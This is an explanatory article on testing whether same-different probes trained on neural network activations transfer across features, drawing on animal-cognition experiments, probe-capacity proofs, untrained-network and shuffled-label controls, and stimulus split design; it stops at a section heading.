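# Testing whether a same-different probe transfers from one feature to another

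## What the test is and where its logic comes from

A same-different probe is a simple classifier that uses a neural network's internal activity to predict whether two items match. The transfer test checks whether a probe trained on one kind of match, such as colour, also works on another, such as shape, without further training. If it does, the network may have a signal for sameness that does not depend on which feature is being compared. The procedure predates its use on neural networks. Psychologists have long used it on birds, monkeys and insects to distinguish animals that have learned a relation from those that have memorised a set of pictures.

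A researcher can run the test on a network that processes images. She prepares pictures of two discs, which share a colour in half of the pictures and differ in colour in the other half. She runs the pictures through the network, records its internal activity, and fits a probe that separates the matching pairs from the rest. She then applies the same probe, without refitting it, to the network's activity on pictures of two grey figures. Half of these pictures show matching shapes (two triangles) and half show different shapes (a triangle and a square). If the probe had picked up only a signal for matching colour, it would output "same" for every picture, because both figures are always grey, and it would be right half the time. If it scores well above half, one possible explanation is that it picked up a signal for sameness in general.

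The *activations* of a network are the numbers its units produce in response to an input. The network computes them in stages called *layers*, and the activations of one layer for one picture form a list of numbers, the vector *h*. A *linear probe* multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*. This gives the score *w·h + b*, where *w* is the list of weights. A score above zero counts as "same" and a score below zero as "different". Training changes only *w* and *b*. The network stays fixed, so researchers call its activations *frozen*.

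A *dimension* is a respect in which two items can match, such as colour, shape, texture or the identity of a word. A *value* is one setting of a dimension, such as red or triangle. The *source* is the dimension or stimulus set on which the researcher trains the probe, and the *target* is the one on which she tests it without retraining. *Transfer accuracy* is the share of target pairs that the probe classifies correctly. She hopes to find *invariance*, which means that the signal for same or different remains constant while the perceptual content changes. She has to guard against a *shortcut*, a property that predicts the label in her stimuli but isn't the relation under test.

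### Steps away from the training pairs

A test can be more or less similar to the training material, and each step away from that material rules out a different simple explanation of the probe's success. The examples assume a probe trained on coloured discs.

| What is new in the test | Example | What success rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Images of old pairs | Red with red again, at other positions | Memory of particular pictures |
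| Combinations of known values | Red with green, after training on red with blue and green with yellow | A stored list of pairs and their labels |
| Values of the same dimension | Purple and orange, both absent from training | Rules tied to particular colours |
| The dimension | Grey figures that differ in shape | A signal for colour matches alone |
| The stimulus family | Photographs of objects in place of flat figures | A cue peculiar to one style of picture |
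| The modality | Written words, sounds or odours | Any cue confined to vision |

The steps are less distinct in practice than in a table. A new value can be so close to an old one (orange next to red) that the probe treats it as the old one. A shortcut that carries over with the label is a bigger problem, because testing on a more distant feature helps only against cues that don't carry over. In the test with discs and grey figures, both kinds of "same" picture contain two identical patches, so a detector of identical patches would pass the change of dimension without representing colour or shape.

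### Why psychologists made transfer the criterion

An animal may classify its training pairs correctly without knowing anything about sameness. Eight pictures make 64 ordered pairs, eight "same" and 56 "different", and a pigeon can memorize them all. Katz, Wright and Bodily, in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* (2007), call this item-specific learning. They describe two forms: the animal may learn each display as a single pattern, or it may learn rules such as "if the sample is a duck, choose the duck".

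An experiment that Wright published in 1997 tested what pigeons learn when they are trained to match pictures. The pigeons saw a sample cartoon and had to peck whichever of two further cartoons matched it. Three cartoons (an apple, a duck and some grapes) yield twelve displays. Wright trained each bird on six and held back the other six, which recombine the same cartoons. A bird that had learned if-then rules should choose correctly on the held-back displays, while a bird that had learned whole patterns should fail. Birds that had to peck the sample once, or not at all, failed. Those that had to peck it twenty times did as well on the held-back displays as in training, and equally well on cartoons they had never seen. All the birds mastered the training task, so training accuracy alone could not have shown that the number of pecks required changed what they learned.

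Katz and colleagues draw three requirements from work of this sort. The test items must be new and unlike the training items. They must not recur, or the animal can learn them during the test. And accuracy on new items should equal accuracy on the old ones. To justify this last requirement, the strictest, they describe a hypothetical animal that scores 90% on its training pairs and 70% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. The animal might use the relation for some choices and resemblance to old items for others, or it might use only one of the two throughout, and a score of 70% is consistent with all of these possibilities.

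Researchers disagree about how different the new items must be from the old ones. In experiments by Katz and colleagues, pigeons and monkeys passed with new pictures. Researchers who later worked with budgerigars wanted transfer to another dimension, and a group that studied wasps thought resemblance could explain even that if the test stayed within one sense. The experiments below include these stricter tests, and all of them measure behaviour.

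### Honeybees, wasps and budgerigars

The honeybee experiments, published in 2001, came from Martin Giurfa's laboratory in Berlin and a group in Canberra. A bee flew past a sample, such as a blue disc, at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze, then chose between two arms, one marked blue and the other yellow. The arm that matched the sample held sugar solution, and the sample changed between visits. Giurfa (2021) describes the central comparison in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*. One group of bees had 60 trials with two colours, another had 60 with vertical and horizontal black-and-white gratings, and each group then faced the other's stimuli. Both groups chose the match. In *same difference*, a news item on the study, Lee reports p < 0.0005 for the transfer from colours to patterns.

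Srinivasan and Zhang (2003), two of the experimenters, report in *Small Brains, Smart Minds* that the rule also transferred across senses, since bees that had learned to match odours could immediately match colours. Other bees, which found sugar only behind the stimulus that did *not* match, transferred that rule from colours to gratings and from gratings to colours. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) reports that the bees averaged about 75% correct on both familiar and new stimuli. The transfer tests offered no reward, so the bees could not have learned the answers during them. If full transfer means equal accuracy on familiar and new stimuli, the bees achieved it, though their accuracy was modest.

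It is less clear what the bees transferred. A bee in this maze has to register whether the stimulus in front of it is the one it passed a few seconds earlier, and never has to judge two side by side. Cope and colleagues built a simple model of the bee brain that can do this. Certain cells in a bee's brain respond up to 50% more weakly when a stimulus repeats. The model includes a further group of neurons with a threshold so high that only an unrepeated stimulus makes them fire. Learning adjusts the connections through which these neurons influence the choice of whether to go. These neurons signal only whether a stimulus is new, so the learned rule extends to other stimuli without more training. The model matches the bees' learning curves and their transfer.

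Giurfa takes the model as evidence that a small brain is enough for the concept. He rejects the suggestion that the bees were only showing their natural loyalty to one kind of flower, because the sample never carried a reward and loyalty cannot explain bees that learn to choose the non-matching stimulus. His reply seems sound, but it does not address the possibility that the bees used a repetition signal. Such a signal would generalise across colours and gratings, yet might not help them compare two discs seen at the same moment.

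Weise, Ortiz and Tibbetts (2022), in *Paper wasps form abstract concept of 'same and different'*, showed wasps both items at once. They put each wasp in a small chamber with pairs of stimuli on its walls. For two minutes the pairs were all of one kind, say "different", and the floor gave a mild shock; for another two minutes the pairs were "same" and the floor was safe. After four such rounds, with eight sets of stimuli in all, the wasp chose between a "same" end and a "different" end of a short maze. It made ten choices with new stimuli of the familiar type, then ten with a new type. The 46 wasps averaged 8.0 correct choices in the first test and 8.3 in the second. Thirteen moved from colours to pictures of wasp faces, thirteen from faces to colours, and 20 from colours to odours. The last group averaged 8.55 correct choices on odours and 7.9 on new colours.

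The correct end of the maze was free of shock, so the wasps could have learned during the test. That is an unlikely explanation, because untrained wasps stayed at chance through the same ten trials, and in the group tested on odours 85% of first choices were correct. The choice of odours is a weaker point. A "same" odour was a single waxy compound, while a "different" odour was a half-and-half blend of two. A wasp could tell a pure smell from a mixed one without comparing two items, and if it had learned from the colours to prefer uniform things to varied ones, that preference would be enough to pick the correct odour. Pigeons are known to respond to this kind of variety in larger displays.

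The budgerigar study comes closest to the probe test's design because it used two sources and several targets. Song, Luo and colleagues, in *Stimulus-dependent emergence of understanding the ‘same–different’ concept in budgerigars* (2024), trained ten birds on grey figures that matched or differed in size, and ten others on discs that matched or differed in colour. Each bird chose between two dishes, one with a "same" pair on its lid and one with a "different" pair, and found seed under the "same" pair. Training used eight problems, and a bird passed once it got at least 75% right in three successive blocks of 100 trials.

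All ten birds in the colour group passed. In the size group only five did, and the rest were still at chance after 5,000 trials. On transfer the order reversed:

| | Trained on size | Trained on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Birds that learned the task | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| New values of the trained dimension | Above chance | 67% correct |
| The other group's dimension | Above chance on colour | 56% correct on size |
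| Shape, geometric type, number of dots | Above chance on all three | No reliable group effect |

Only one of the ten birds trained on colour transferred to everything. Song and colleagues suspect that most of the others had learned to look for two identical figures, or had memorised pairs one at a time. Size was the only new category in which the group beat chance, and the only one in which the "same" figures were identical in every respect, as they had been in the colour training. Looking for identical figures would have helped far less in the shape test, where a "same" pair might be a large and a small lightning bolt. To a bird from the size group, that pair resembled the wrong answer from its training, but those birds still chose it over a pair that differed in both size and symbol.

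This result may not carry over to probes, for two reasons. First, only five birds, half of the group, solved what was a hard problem. If size pairs are difficult to memorise, the training may have filtered out every bird that had not found the relation. Second, the birds saw two pairs at once and could pick the more alike, whereas a probe classifies one pair at a time against a fixed threshold. Katz and colleagues note that choosing between two pairs is easier, by a factor of √2 in the standard measure of detectability.

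Even so, the dependence on the source seems real, and it also appears within a single dimension. Chow et al. (2022) taught bumblebees to roll a ball to a goal of the same colour, using two colours, and then tested them with a third. Bees trained on blue and yellow did very well on orange-red, but those trained on blue and orange-red were at chance on yellow, and those trained on yellow and orange-red failed on blue. The same task can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether bumblebees have the concept, depending on the training colours. For a probe, the obvious precaution is to run the test in both directions, swapping source and target. The number of training values also matters.

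### Matching one relation to another

A single comparison is enough in all these tasks, but relational match-to-sample requires more than one. The animal sees a sample pair, either two matching items (AA) or two that differ (CD), and then chooses between two further pairs, one matching (BB) and one not (EF). The correct choice is BB after AA and EF after CD. No item from the sample appears in either option, so the animal cannot find the answer by looking for something it has just seen. It has to work out the relation within each pair, and then compare those relations to find the option that matches the sample.

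Weise and colleagues claim that their wasps' task already requires this, since a wasp must relate new pairs to its training pairs. That seems too strong, because the safe answer never changed for any one wasp. A wasp trained towards "same" pairs needed only to detect sameness and approach it. In relational match-to-sample, the right answer depends on the sample, so an animal that always chooses the matching pair scores no better than chance.

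Song and colleagues report that hooded crows and Amazon parrots have passed such tests with figures that matched or differed in size, shape or colour. They add that critics still think a simpler perceptual rule could explain the results. A bird could, for instance, choose correctly on every trial by pairing uniform samples with uniform options and varied samples with varied options.

A probe version would use four items and train the probe to detect whether the two pairs stand in the same relation. A network could clearly encode whether each pair matches and still fail this test, because it may not compare the two signals.

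### Transfer in behaviour and transfer on frozen activations

Training changes an animal before its transfer test. If a budgerigar ends up with a general rule, it may have formed the rule over thousands of rewarded trials, or it may have had the rule before training. Giurfa acknowledges the same uncertainty about the bees, which were experienced foragers whose history nobody could control. The uncertainty also applies to a *fine-tuned* network, one whose own weights the researcher has adjusted on the source task before testing it on the target. Success there shows that the network and its training together can produce a general comparison.

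Training a probe on frozen activations does not change the network, and a linear probe has almost no capacity to make the comparison itself. Suppose a layer only encoded the two colours separately, with one part of the vector for the left disc and another for the right. The probe's score would then be the sum of two amounts, one for each disc. The scores for red-red and blue-blue would add up to the same total as the scores for red-blue and blue-red, because both totals contain the same four amounts. The two "same" pairs therefore could not both score above the threshold while the two "different" pairs scored below it. Cope and colleagues make the related point that the bees' training problem is an exclusive-or, which a network can solve only with a hidden layer between input and output. If a linear probe does separate the pairs, the network has already combined the two items in some way,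 possibly through a shortcut.

However, behaviour also has an advantage over a probe, because a bee that flies to the matching arm has used whatever signal it had. A probe that transfers shows only that a signal can be read from outside the network, which may not use it. In the bee model, for example, cells respond more weakly to repeated stimuli even before training. A probe on those cells could therefore probably tell repeated stimuli of any kind from new ones before the model has learned which arm to choose.

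## Choosing the activations and the form of the probe

A transfer score depends on which activations the probe receives and what it can compute from them. If the probe is powerful enough to compare two items itself, it may score well even when the network has not compared them. It can also miss a comparison the network has made if it reads the wrong activations.

### Where to read the activations

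Many image networks are *vision transformers*, which cut a picture into square patches and keep one vector, called a *token*, for each patch. In every layer, a step called *attention* mixes information from other tokens into each token. Most vision transformers also keep a summary token for the whole image. Language models work similarly, with a token for each word or piece of a word. The researcher therefore has to choose which tokens the probe reads, and at which layer.

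| Reading point | What a probe can find there | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One object's tokens | The object's colour and shape, and in later layers perhaps whether it matches the other object | The network may store the comparison elsewhere |
| Both objects' tokens, joined end to end or averaged | Everything that either object's tokens hold | A powerful probe can make the comparison itself |
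| The summary token | Relations that have become part of the description of the whole image | The network may compute a relation and not pass it on |
| The position where the model answers | Whatever is available when the model produces its output | The relation may be mixed up with the wording of the question and the coming answer |

The best tokens to probe can change from layer to layer. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) tracked attention in vision transformers fine-tuned to judge whether two coloured shapes matched. In a 12-layer CLIP model, pretrained to match images with captions, each object's tokens at first attended mostly to that object, peaking at layer 3. Attention to the other object peaked at layer 6. After that, the objects' tokens directed nearly all their attention to background patches, and Lepori and colleagues suggest that the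 processing may have moved there. If so, a probe that reads only the objects' tokens in a late layer could miss the result of the comparison. But these networks were trained on the task, and a frozen network that was never trained to compare shapes may not go through the same stages.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much it matters where the activations are read when probing for a related kind of information, which colour goes with which shape. They showed pictures of 18 coloured shapes to DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. A list of the colours and shapes in a picture can leave uncertainty about which objects are present, and they measured how much of that remaining uncertainty the activations could remove. From the summary token, a linear probe recovered 0.8% of this information, a quadratic probe (which multiplies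 pairs of activations) recovered 37.9%, and a four-layer network recovered 42.4%. A probe that could pick out individual patches recovered 94.1%.

By a more standard measure, the linear probe had looked fairly good, with 37.4% fewer errors than a rule that always gives the more common answer. But nearly all of that gain came from information about which colours and shapes were in the picture. The 94.1% also needs careful interpretation. A token that covers a red square contains both "red" and "square" because it covers a single place, so the probe only has to find the right patch. Similarly, when the probe tests for sameness, the tokens of two objects together contain all the information needed to compare them, whether or not the network has done so.

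### Why a linear probe cannot compare two separate items

Suppose the left object has value *a*, the right object has value *b*, and the network has not yet combined them. Each activation then depends on *a* alone, on *b* alone, or on a simple sum of the two effects. This is the situation when a researcher joins or averages the tokens of two objects before attention has carried anything between them. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, so its score splits in the same way:

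*s(a, b) = f(a) + g(b) + c*

Here *f* is the contribution of the left object, *g* that of the right object, and *c* a constant. With two colours, this gives the equal totals from the earlier example of two discs:

*s(red, red) + s(blue, blue) = f(red) + f(blue) + g(red) + g(blue) + 2c = s(red, blue) + s(blue, red)*

The probe must therefore get at least one of the four pairs wrong. It can get the other three right. Let *f* be 1 for red and 0 for blue, let *g* be −1 for red and 0 for blue, and let *c* be ½:

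| Left, right | Score | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | ½ | Same | Yes |
| Blue, blue | ½ | Same | Yes |
| Red, blue | 1½ | Same | No |
| Blue, red | −½ | Different | Yes |

With more than two colours, the probe's accuracy still cannot exceed 75% on a balanced set. In such a set, half the pictures match, all matches are equally common, and all ordered mismatches are equally common. Drawing a picture from it is equivalent to choosing two different colours at random and then choosing at random one of the four ordered pairs they form. The probe classifies at most three of those four pairs correctly. It can reach exactly 75% by assigning each colour a different number and outputting "same" whenever the left colour's number is at least as large as the right colour's.

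A probe can therefore score 70% on the source, which looks well above chance, even if the network has not compared the items. The balance of the set matters just as much. If the researcher leaves out blue-red but keeps red-blue, a linear probe can score 100% on the three remaining pairs (as in the table above, with the colours' roles reversed). Both the source and the target therefore need every mismatch in both orders.

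Comparing the probe's mean score on "same" pairs with its mean score on "different" pairs is a more sensitive check than accuracy. In a balanced set, *f* and *g* each have the same average over both kinds of pair, so an additive score has the same mean for both. If the means on held-out pictures differ by more than chance would explain, and the researcher has also balanced positions and other incidental properties, the activations contain something that depends on the combination of the two items.

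A linear probe that scores above 75% on properly balanced pairs therefore shows that the network has already combined the items in a way that separates matches from mismatches. Failure shows only that the property isn't *linearly* readable at the chosen point, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in a summary of earlier work on probes.

### Probes that do the comparing themselves

The proof does not apply to a probe that can combine the two items. Such a probe might receive the absolute or squared differences between matching coordinates of their vectors, or the products of those coordinates. The most general of the common forms is the *quadratic* or *bilinear* probe, which scores two vectors *x* and *y* by *xᵀWy + b*. The matrix *W* holds a weight for every product of a coordinate of *x* with a coordinate of *y*.

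A probe with a hidden layer can also compare. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, construct a solution by hand from four hidden units, each of which passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. If *S₁* and *S₂* are the sums of the numbers in each item's vector, the four units together compute

*|S₁ + S₂| − ρ|S₁ − S₂|*

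The score is positive for a match, because the second term vanishes, and negative for two different random vectors with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, or about 94% when ρ is 10. Networks of this kind can also learn such a solution. When the hidden weights can change substantially during training, Tong and Pehlevan's approximation predicts nearly perfect accuracy on unseen items after training on only five items. A probe with a hidden layer may therefore pass a test on new colours because the *probe* has learned to compare colours.

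On a new dimension, the same kind of probe can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. Suppose each object's vector has one coordinate *k* for colour and one coordinate *m* for shape, and the probe computes

*c − p(k₁ − k₂)² − q(m₁ − m₂)²*

The researcher trains the probe on discs. The two shapes are always equal, so *q* never affects the training score, and the usual penalty on large weights pushes it towards zero. She then tests the probe on grey figures. The colours are now always equal and *q* is near zero, so every pair gets a score close to *c*. The probe outputs "same" for all of them and is right half the time. This would happen even if another part of the network held a perfect signal for sameness. A probe based on differences can also erase such a signal. If the network stores "these match" in the tokens of both objects, subtracting one token from the other removes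 it.

Successful transfer can be just as misleading. If the researcher fixes *p* and *q* at 1, the probe transfers from colour to shape in any network that encodes both features on a similar scale. This transfer reflects how the network encodes colour and shape, but the probe still computes the comparison itself.

For the transfer test, a linear probe on activations that describe the whole pair seems the better choice. A comparing probe is more useful as a diagnostic. If it succeeds on shapes where the linear probe fails, the network distinguishes the shapes well enough for an outside classifier to compare them, so the researcher can rule out missing shape information as the reason the linear probe failed.

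### The same-object probe

The best-developed example of a comparing probe tests whether two image patches belong to the same *object*, which is slightly different from testing whether they match on a feature. If two red cars look identical, a patch from one and a patch from the other should still count as "different". Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained such probes on frozen activations from photographs of ordinary scenes. In each pass through the images, they sampled 64 patches per image and classified every pair.

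Li and colleagues compared several forms of probe. Their linear probe added a score for one patch to a score for the other, which is the additive form in the proof. Another probe assigned each patch to an object or a category and then checked whether the assignments agreed. The quadratic probe did better than all of these from the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards, and reached 90.20% accuracy. Most patch pairs come from different objects, so a rule that always answers "different" scores 72.6%. The quadratic probe made about 64% fewer errors than that rule. A single threshold on the distance between two patch vectors scored 77.16%.

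Given the proof, we would expect the quadratic form to do better, because each vector mainly describes its own patch. Li and colleagues interpret its advantage as evidence that the network represents the relation in quadratic form, and they point out that attention also works by multiplying pairs of vectors. They may be right, but the result is equally compatible with the network marking each patch with information about its object and the probe comparing the marks.

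They also compared networks with different kinds of pretraining and found the weakest result in MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. They concluded that the ability depends on the training objective and doesn't follow automatically from the architecture. *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026), a follow-up, makes this conclusion harder to accept. Tartaglini and Lepori trained the same kind of quadratic probe on pictures of two identical blobs placed close together. They also tested scrambled versions, with each blob's patches rotated or shuffled so that the outline no longer formed a continuous line.

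| Pretraining | Ordinary scenes, large models | Intact blobs, smaller models | Scrambled blobs, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 98.7% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet category labels | 84.2% | 95.5% | 84.7% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 91.3% | 81.3% |
| MAE | 76.3% | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| Always giving the commoner answer | 72.6% | 50.1% | 50.1% |

MAE had the highest score on the blobs. This doesn't contradict the earlier measurement, because the models were smaller and the pictures much simpler, but it means a weak score on photographs cannot show that MAE lacks the ability in general. Scrambling the pictures, which breaks up the continuous outlines, lowered accuracy by roughly ten points. The remaining accuracy, still far above 50%, must come from cues such as how close the patches are. Some of the drop may only reflect that the probe was trained on intact blobs.

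Proximity is a serious concern for the original result as well. In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of patches from one object with pairs from two objects of the same category. Proximity alone separated the two kinds of pair with an AUC of 0.79, where the AUC is the chance that a random same-object pair scores above a random different-object pair. They then matched the distance and direction between patches across the two kinds of pair, which brought the AUC for proximity down to chance. On the matched pairs, the plain similarity of two patches' activations gave AUCs between 0.55 and 0.63 in eight networks, while measures taken from inside the attention step gave between 0.62 and 0.81. Sabri and colleagues trained no probe, and a trained one might well find more, but some of the 90.20% probably rests on proximity and category.

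Li and colleagues also changed the activations. They used the trained probe to isolate the component of each patch vector that the probe relied on, then shuffled this component among the patches of an image. A standard score for outlining each object separately fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and the network did worse on its own training objective. When they instead moved each patch's component to the average for its true object, the outlining score rose to 37.0. The rise is stronger evidence than the drop, since shuffling any large component might hurt performance. But a quadratic probe's component can include colour and position along with object membership, and Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance.

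### Random features and the untrained copy

The additive proof shows that a linear probe can succeed only if a nonlinear step has already combined the two items. That step doesn't have to come from training, because a network with random weights also has nonlinear units, and enough of them can make sameness linearly readable by accident.

A linear probe can act as a crude detector of matches, even for new items, in a network that nobody has trained to compare anything. For example, a unit might multiply the left item's vector by random weights *p* and the right item's vector by random weights *q*, add the results, and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In units where *p* and *q* happen to point in similar directions, the contributions of matching items tend to have the same sign, so the total is larger in size and the average output is higher. In units where *p* and *q*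 point in nearly opposite directions, the contributions of matching items tend to cancel. The probe can therefore detect matches by giving positive weight to units of the first kind and negative weight to units of the second.

Tong and Pehlevan prove a version of this for very wide networks whose hidden weights barely move from their random starting values. Such a network can classify pairs of unseen items, but the number of training items it needs grows, at worst, with the square of the length of the item vectors, so vectors ten times as long could require a hundred times as many items. A linear probe on an untrained network is similar to this case. The bound suggests that random features will seldom be enough when items are complicated and the source contains few values. The danger is greater with eight flat colours on a plain background, because they vary in only a few ways.

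An untrained copy of the network is therefore a necessary control. The researcher gives the same architecture fresh random weights, shows it the same pictures, and trains the same probe on activations from the same point. She repeats this with several sets of random weights and records both source and transfer accuracy. If the untrained copies transfer as well as the trained network, what the network learned isn't needed to explain the result. In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) draws the same lesson from language studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information even from random features.

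The same-object studies are inconsistent in using untrained networks as a control. Li and colleagues list no untrained network among their baselines, and they base their argument that architecture alone is not enough largely on MAE's weak score. Tartaglini and Lepori examined untrained networks for attention that follows continuous outlines and found none after the first layer, but this doesn't show how well a quadratic probe would do on those networks. Sabri and colleagues found that one of their attention measures fell close to chance in an untrained network.

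### Probe capacity and shuffled labels

Even a linear probe can memorise its training pictures. The activations of one layer may contain a thousand numbers, and if the researcher has only a few hundred pictures, many different sets of weights will classify all of them correctly but may disagree completely on the target pictures. A penalty on large weights (*weight decay*) favours the set with the smallest weights. The researcher should use held-out source pictures both to set the strength of this penalty and to choose the layer, because using the target pictures for either would in effect train the probe on them. An intervention at the chosen layer may still leave the network's output unchanged.

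In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. To measure how much a probe can memorise, they also trained probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can solve this task only by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

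| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 20 points on the meaningless one. Small hidden layers, weight decay and smaller training sets could all improve selectivity, though not at every setting or for every task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular remedy, did not reliably improve it, and neither did stopping training early. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

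For a same-different probe, the equivalent control gives each ordered pair of values, such as red-blue, a random label and keeps it for every picture of that pair. A probe that does well on new pictures of the old pairs has stored a list of pairs and their labels, as pigeons can. If the labels are instead shuffled picture by picture, no rule connects the training pictures with the test pictures, so accuracy should stay at chance. If it doesn't, information about the test set has probably leaked into training. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a shuffled-label control with ten shuffles across three separately trained copies of each model. On a task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, mean accuracy with shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, compared with at least 99.97% with the true labels.

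Selectivity is a limited measure of the probe because it depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained model. Selectivity can also depend on the position the probe reads. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) found selectivity above 25 points at one position and below 10 at another in five variants of a vision-language model.

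A more basic problem is that random labels test how well a probe can memorise, while the main danger in a same-different test is that the probe does the comparison itself. A quadratic probe with few free weights may be bad at memorising arbitrary labels but still able to compute whether two vectors match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but for sameness this inference is safe only if the probe is linear and clearly outperforms the same probe on untrained copies of the model.

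Neither control detects a shortcut in the pictures, since a trained network may pick up a surface cue far better than an untrained one. To account for such shortcuts, *Excess Separability*, a paper on detecting whether a language model has seen test questions in training, uses not only random labels as a baseline but also the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of items. In a same-different test, that classifier would use the raw pixels or simple image statistics. If it also transfers from colour to shape, the stimuli need changing before the probe's score can count as evidence of a general relation.

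## Building stimulus splits that block surface similarity

A picture of two red triangles and a picture of two green stars have more in common than sameness, since each repeats one image in a single colour. A probe could use these other similarities as shortcuts. The researcher guards against this mainly with the *split*, which divides the stimuli into a set for training the probe and a set for testing it.

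### Drawing the pictures

Suppose a researcher wants to test transfer from colour to shape and has eight colours and eight shapes. She sets aside four of each for testing. The source pictures use only the other four colours and four shapes, and she labels them by whether the colours match. The target pictures use only the values she set aside, and she labels them by whether the shapes match. No colour or shape in the target pictures has appeared in training, even as an incidental feature. She can also label pictures made from the new values by whether their colours match, which tests the smaller step of transfer to new colours.

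There are 70 ways to choose four values out of eight, so she can repeat the test with other divisions and report how much the score varies. Bumblebees passed or failed depending on which two colours they had trained on, and the same could happen with a probe.

Four colours form four matching pairs and 12 ordered mismatches, with red-blue and blue-red counted separately. If each matching pair appears three times as often as each mismatch, every colour fills a quarter of the left-hand places and a quarter of the right-hand places, in "same" and "different" pictures alike. The same holds for the four shapes. Crossing colours with shapes gives four kinds of picture:

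| Colours | Shapes | Distinct pairs | Versions of each | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Match | Differ | 48 | 3 | 144 |
| Differ | Match | 48 | 3 | 144 |
| Differ | Differ | 144 | 1 | 144 |

Generating these 576 pictures ten times, with new positions and noise each time, gives 5,760 pictures. This is close to the 6,400 in each set that Lepori and colleagues built from 16 colours and 16 shapes.

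Their procedure is a good model for drawing the objects. They varied the colour within each object. For a red object, they sampled each pixel's red, green and blue values at random around 233, 30 and 90, with a standard deviation of 10. They sampled new values for every picture, so two red objects never had identical pixels and a network could not solve the task by comparing individual pixels.

But this noise blocks little else. An object 28 pixels across covers several hundred pixels, and averaging 400 of them reduces the noise from 10 units to half a unit. After averaging, two red triangles are still nearly identical. Varying the size and angle separately for each object does more to make them differ, provided that the shapes stay distinct (a square turned by 45 degrees looks like a diamond).

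Object positions should vary too. Lepori and colleagues placed objects at random without overlap and shifted each by a few pixels. Puebla and Bowers (2023), in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, showed that position can matter a great deal. They retested a network with a built-in memory for relations, whose designers had reported that it generalised to new objects. The network stayed at chance on every set of pictures, and further tests showed it could learn the task only if each object appeared alone in the centre of its own image.

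### What the irrelevant dimension does

The label in the source pictures doesn't depend on shape, but the researcher must still decide how the two objects' shapes relate. They can always match (design A), never match (design B), or match in half of the pictures, independently of whether the colours match (design C). In the target pictures, colour is the irrelevant feature and follows the same rule.

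| Design | Source "same" | Source "different" | Target "same" | Target "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red triangle, red triangle | Red triangle, blue triangle | Green star, green star | Green star, green cross |
| B | Red triangle, red square | Red triangle, blue square | Green star, yellow star | Green star, yellow cross |
| C | Both of the above, equally often | Both of the above, equally often | Both of the above, equally often | Both of the above, equally often |

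A test that moves from coloured discs to grey figures follows design A, as did the training of the budgerigars that learned with coloured discs.

Consider four detectors that a network might contain. An image-identity detector outputs "same" only when the two objects look alike in every respect. A counter adds up the dimensions on which they match and compares the total with a threshold set on the source. A colour-only detector registers whether the colours match. The last detector compares the objects on whichever dimension the task indicates. Their accuracies, source first and target second, are:

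| Detector | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image identity | 100 / 100 | 50 / 50 | 75 / 75 |
| Counter of matching dimensions | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 75 / 75 |
| Colour only | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 |
| Relation on the indicated dimension | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

In design A, every "same" pair matches on two dimensions and every "different" pair on one. The identity detector is always right, and so is a counter with a threshold between 1 and 2. In design B, every "same" pair matches on one dimension and every "different" pair on none. No two objects are identical, so the identity detector always outputs "different" and is right half the time. A counter still works if its threshold is between 0 and 1.

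In Design C, the identity detector and the counter each score only 75%. The identity detector gets all the "different" pairs right but misses the half of the "same" pairs whose objects differ on the irrelevant dimension. The counter can't separate pairs with exactly one match, because those pairs can have either label. If its threshold is below 1, it gets all the "same" pairs and half of the "different" pairs right. If its threshold is above 1, it gets half of the "same" pairs and all the "different" pairs right.

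The colour-only detector classifies every source pair correctly. In the target, the colours always match, never match or match at random, so its output carries no information about whether the shapes match.

In design C, no detector with a fixed response to each picture can have source and target accuracies that total more than 150%, which is what the first three detectors reach. Suppose a detector's output depends only on whether the colours match and whether the shapes match. In half of the pictures, both match or neither does, so the correct answer is the same for colour and shape, and the detector can be right about both. In the other half, exactly one matches, so the correct answers differ and the detector can be right about only one.

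To score 100% on both, the network needs a *cue*, an input that indicates which dimension to compare, and it must respond differently to the same picture when the cue changes. The researcher should show every picture with both cues, so that neither the picture nor the cue predicts the label by itself. Only design C with a cue separates the fourth detector from the other three.

### Networks that cannot take a cue

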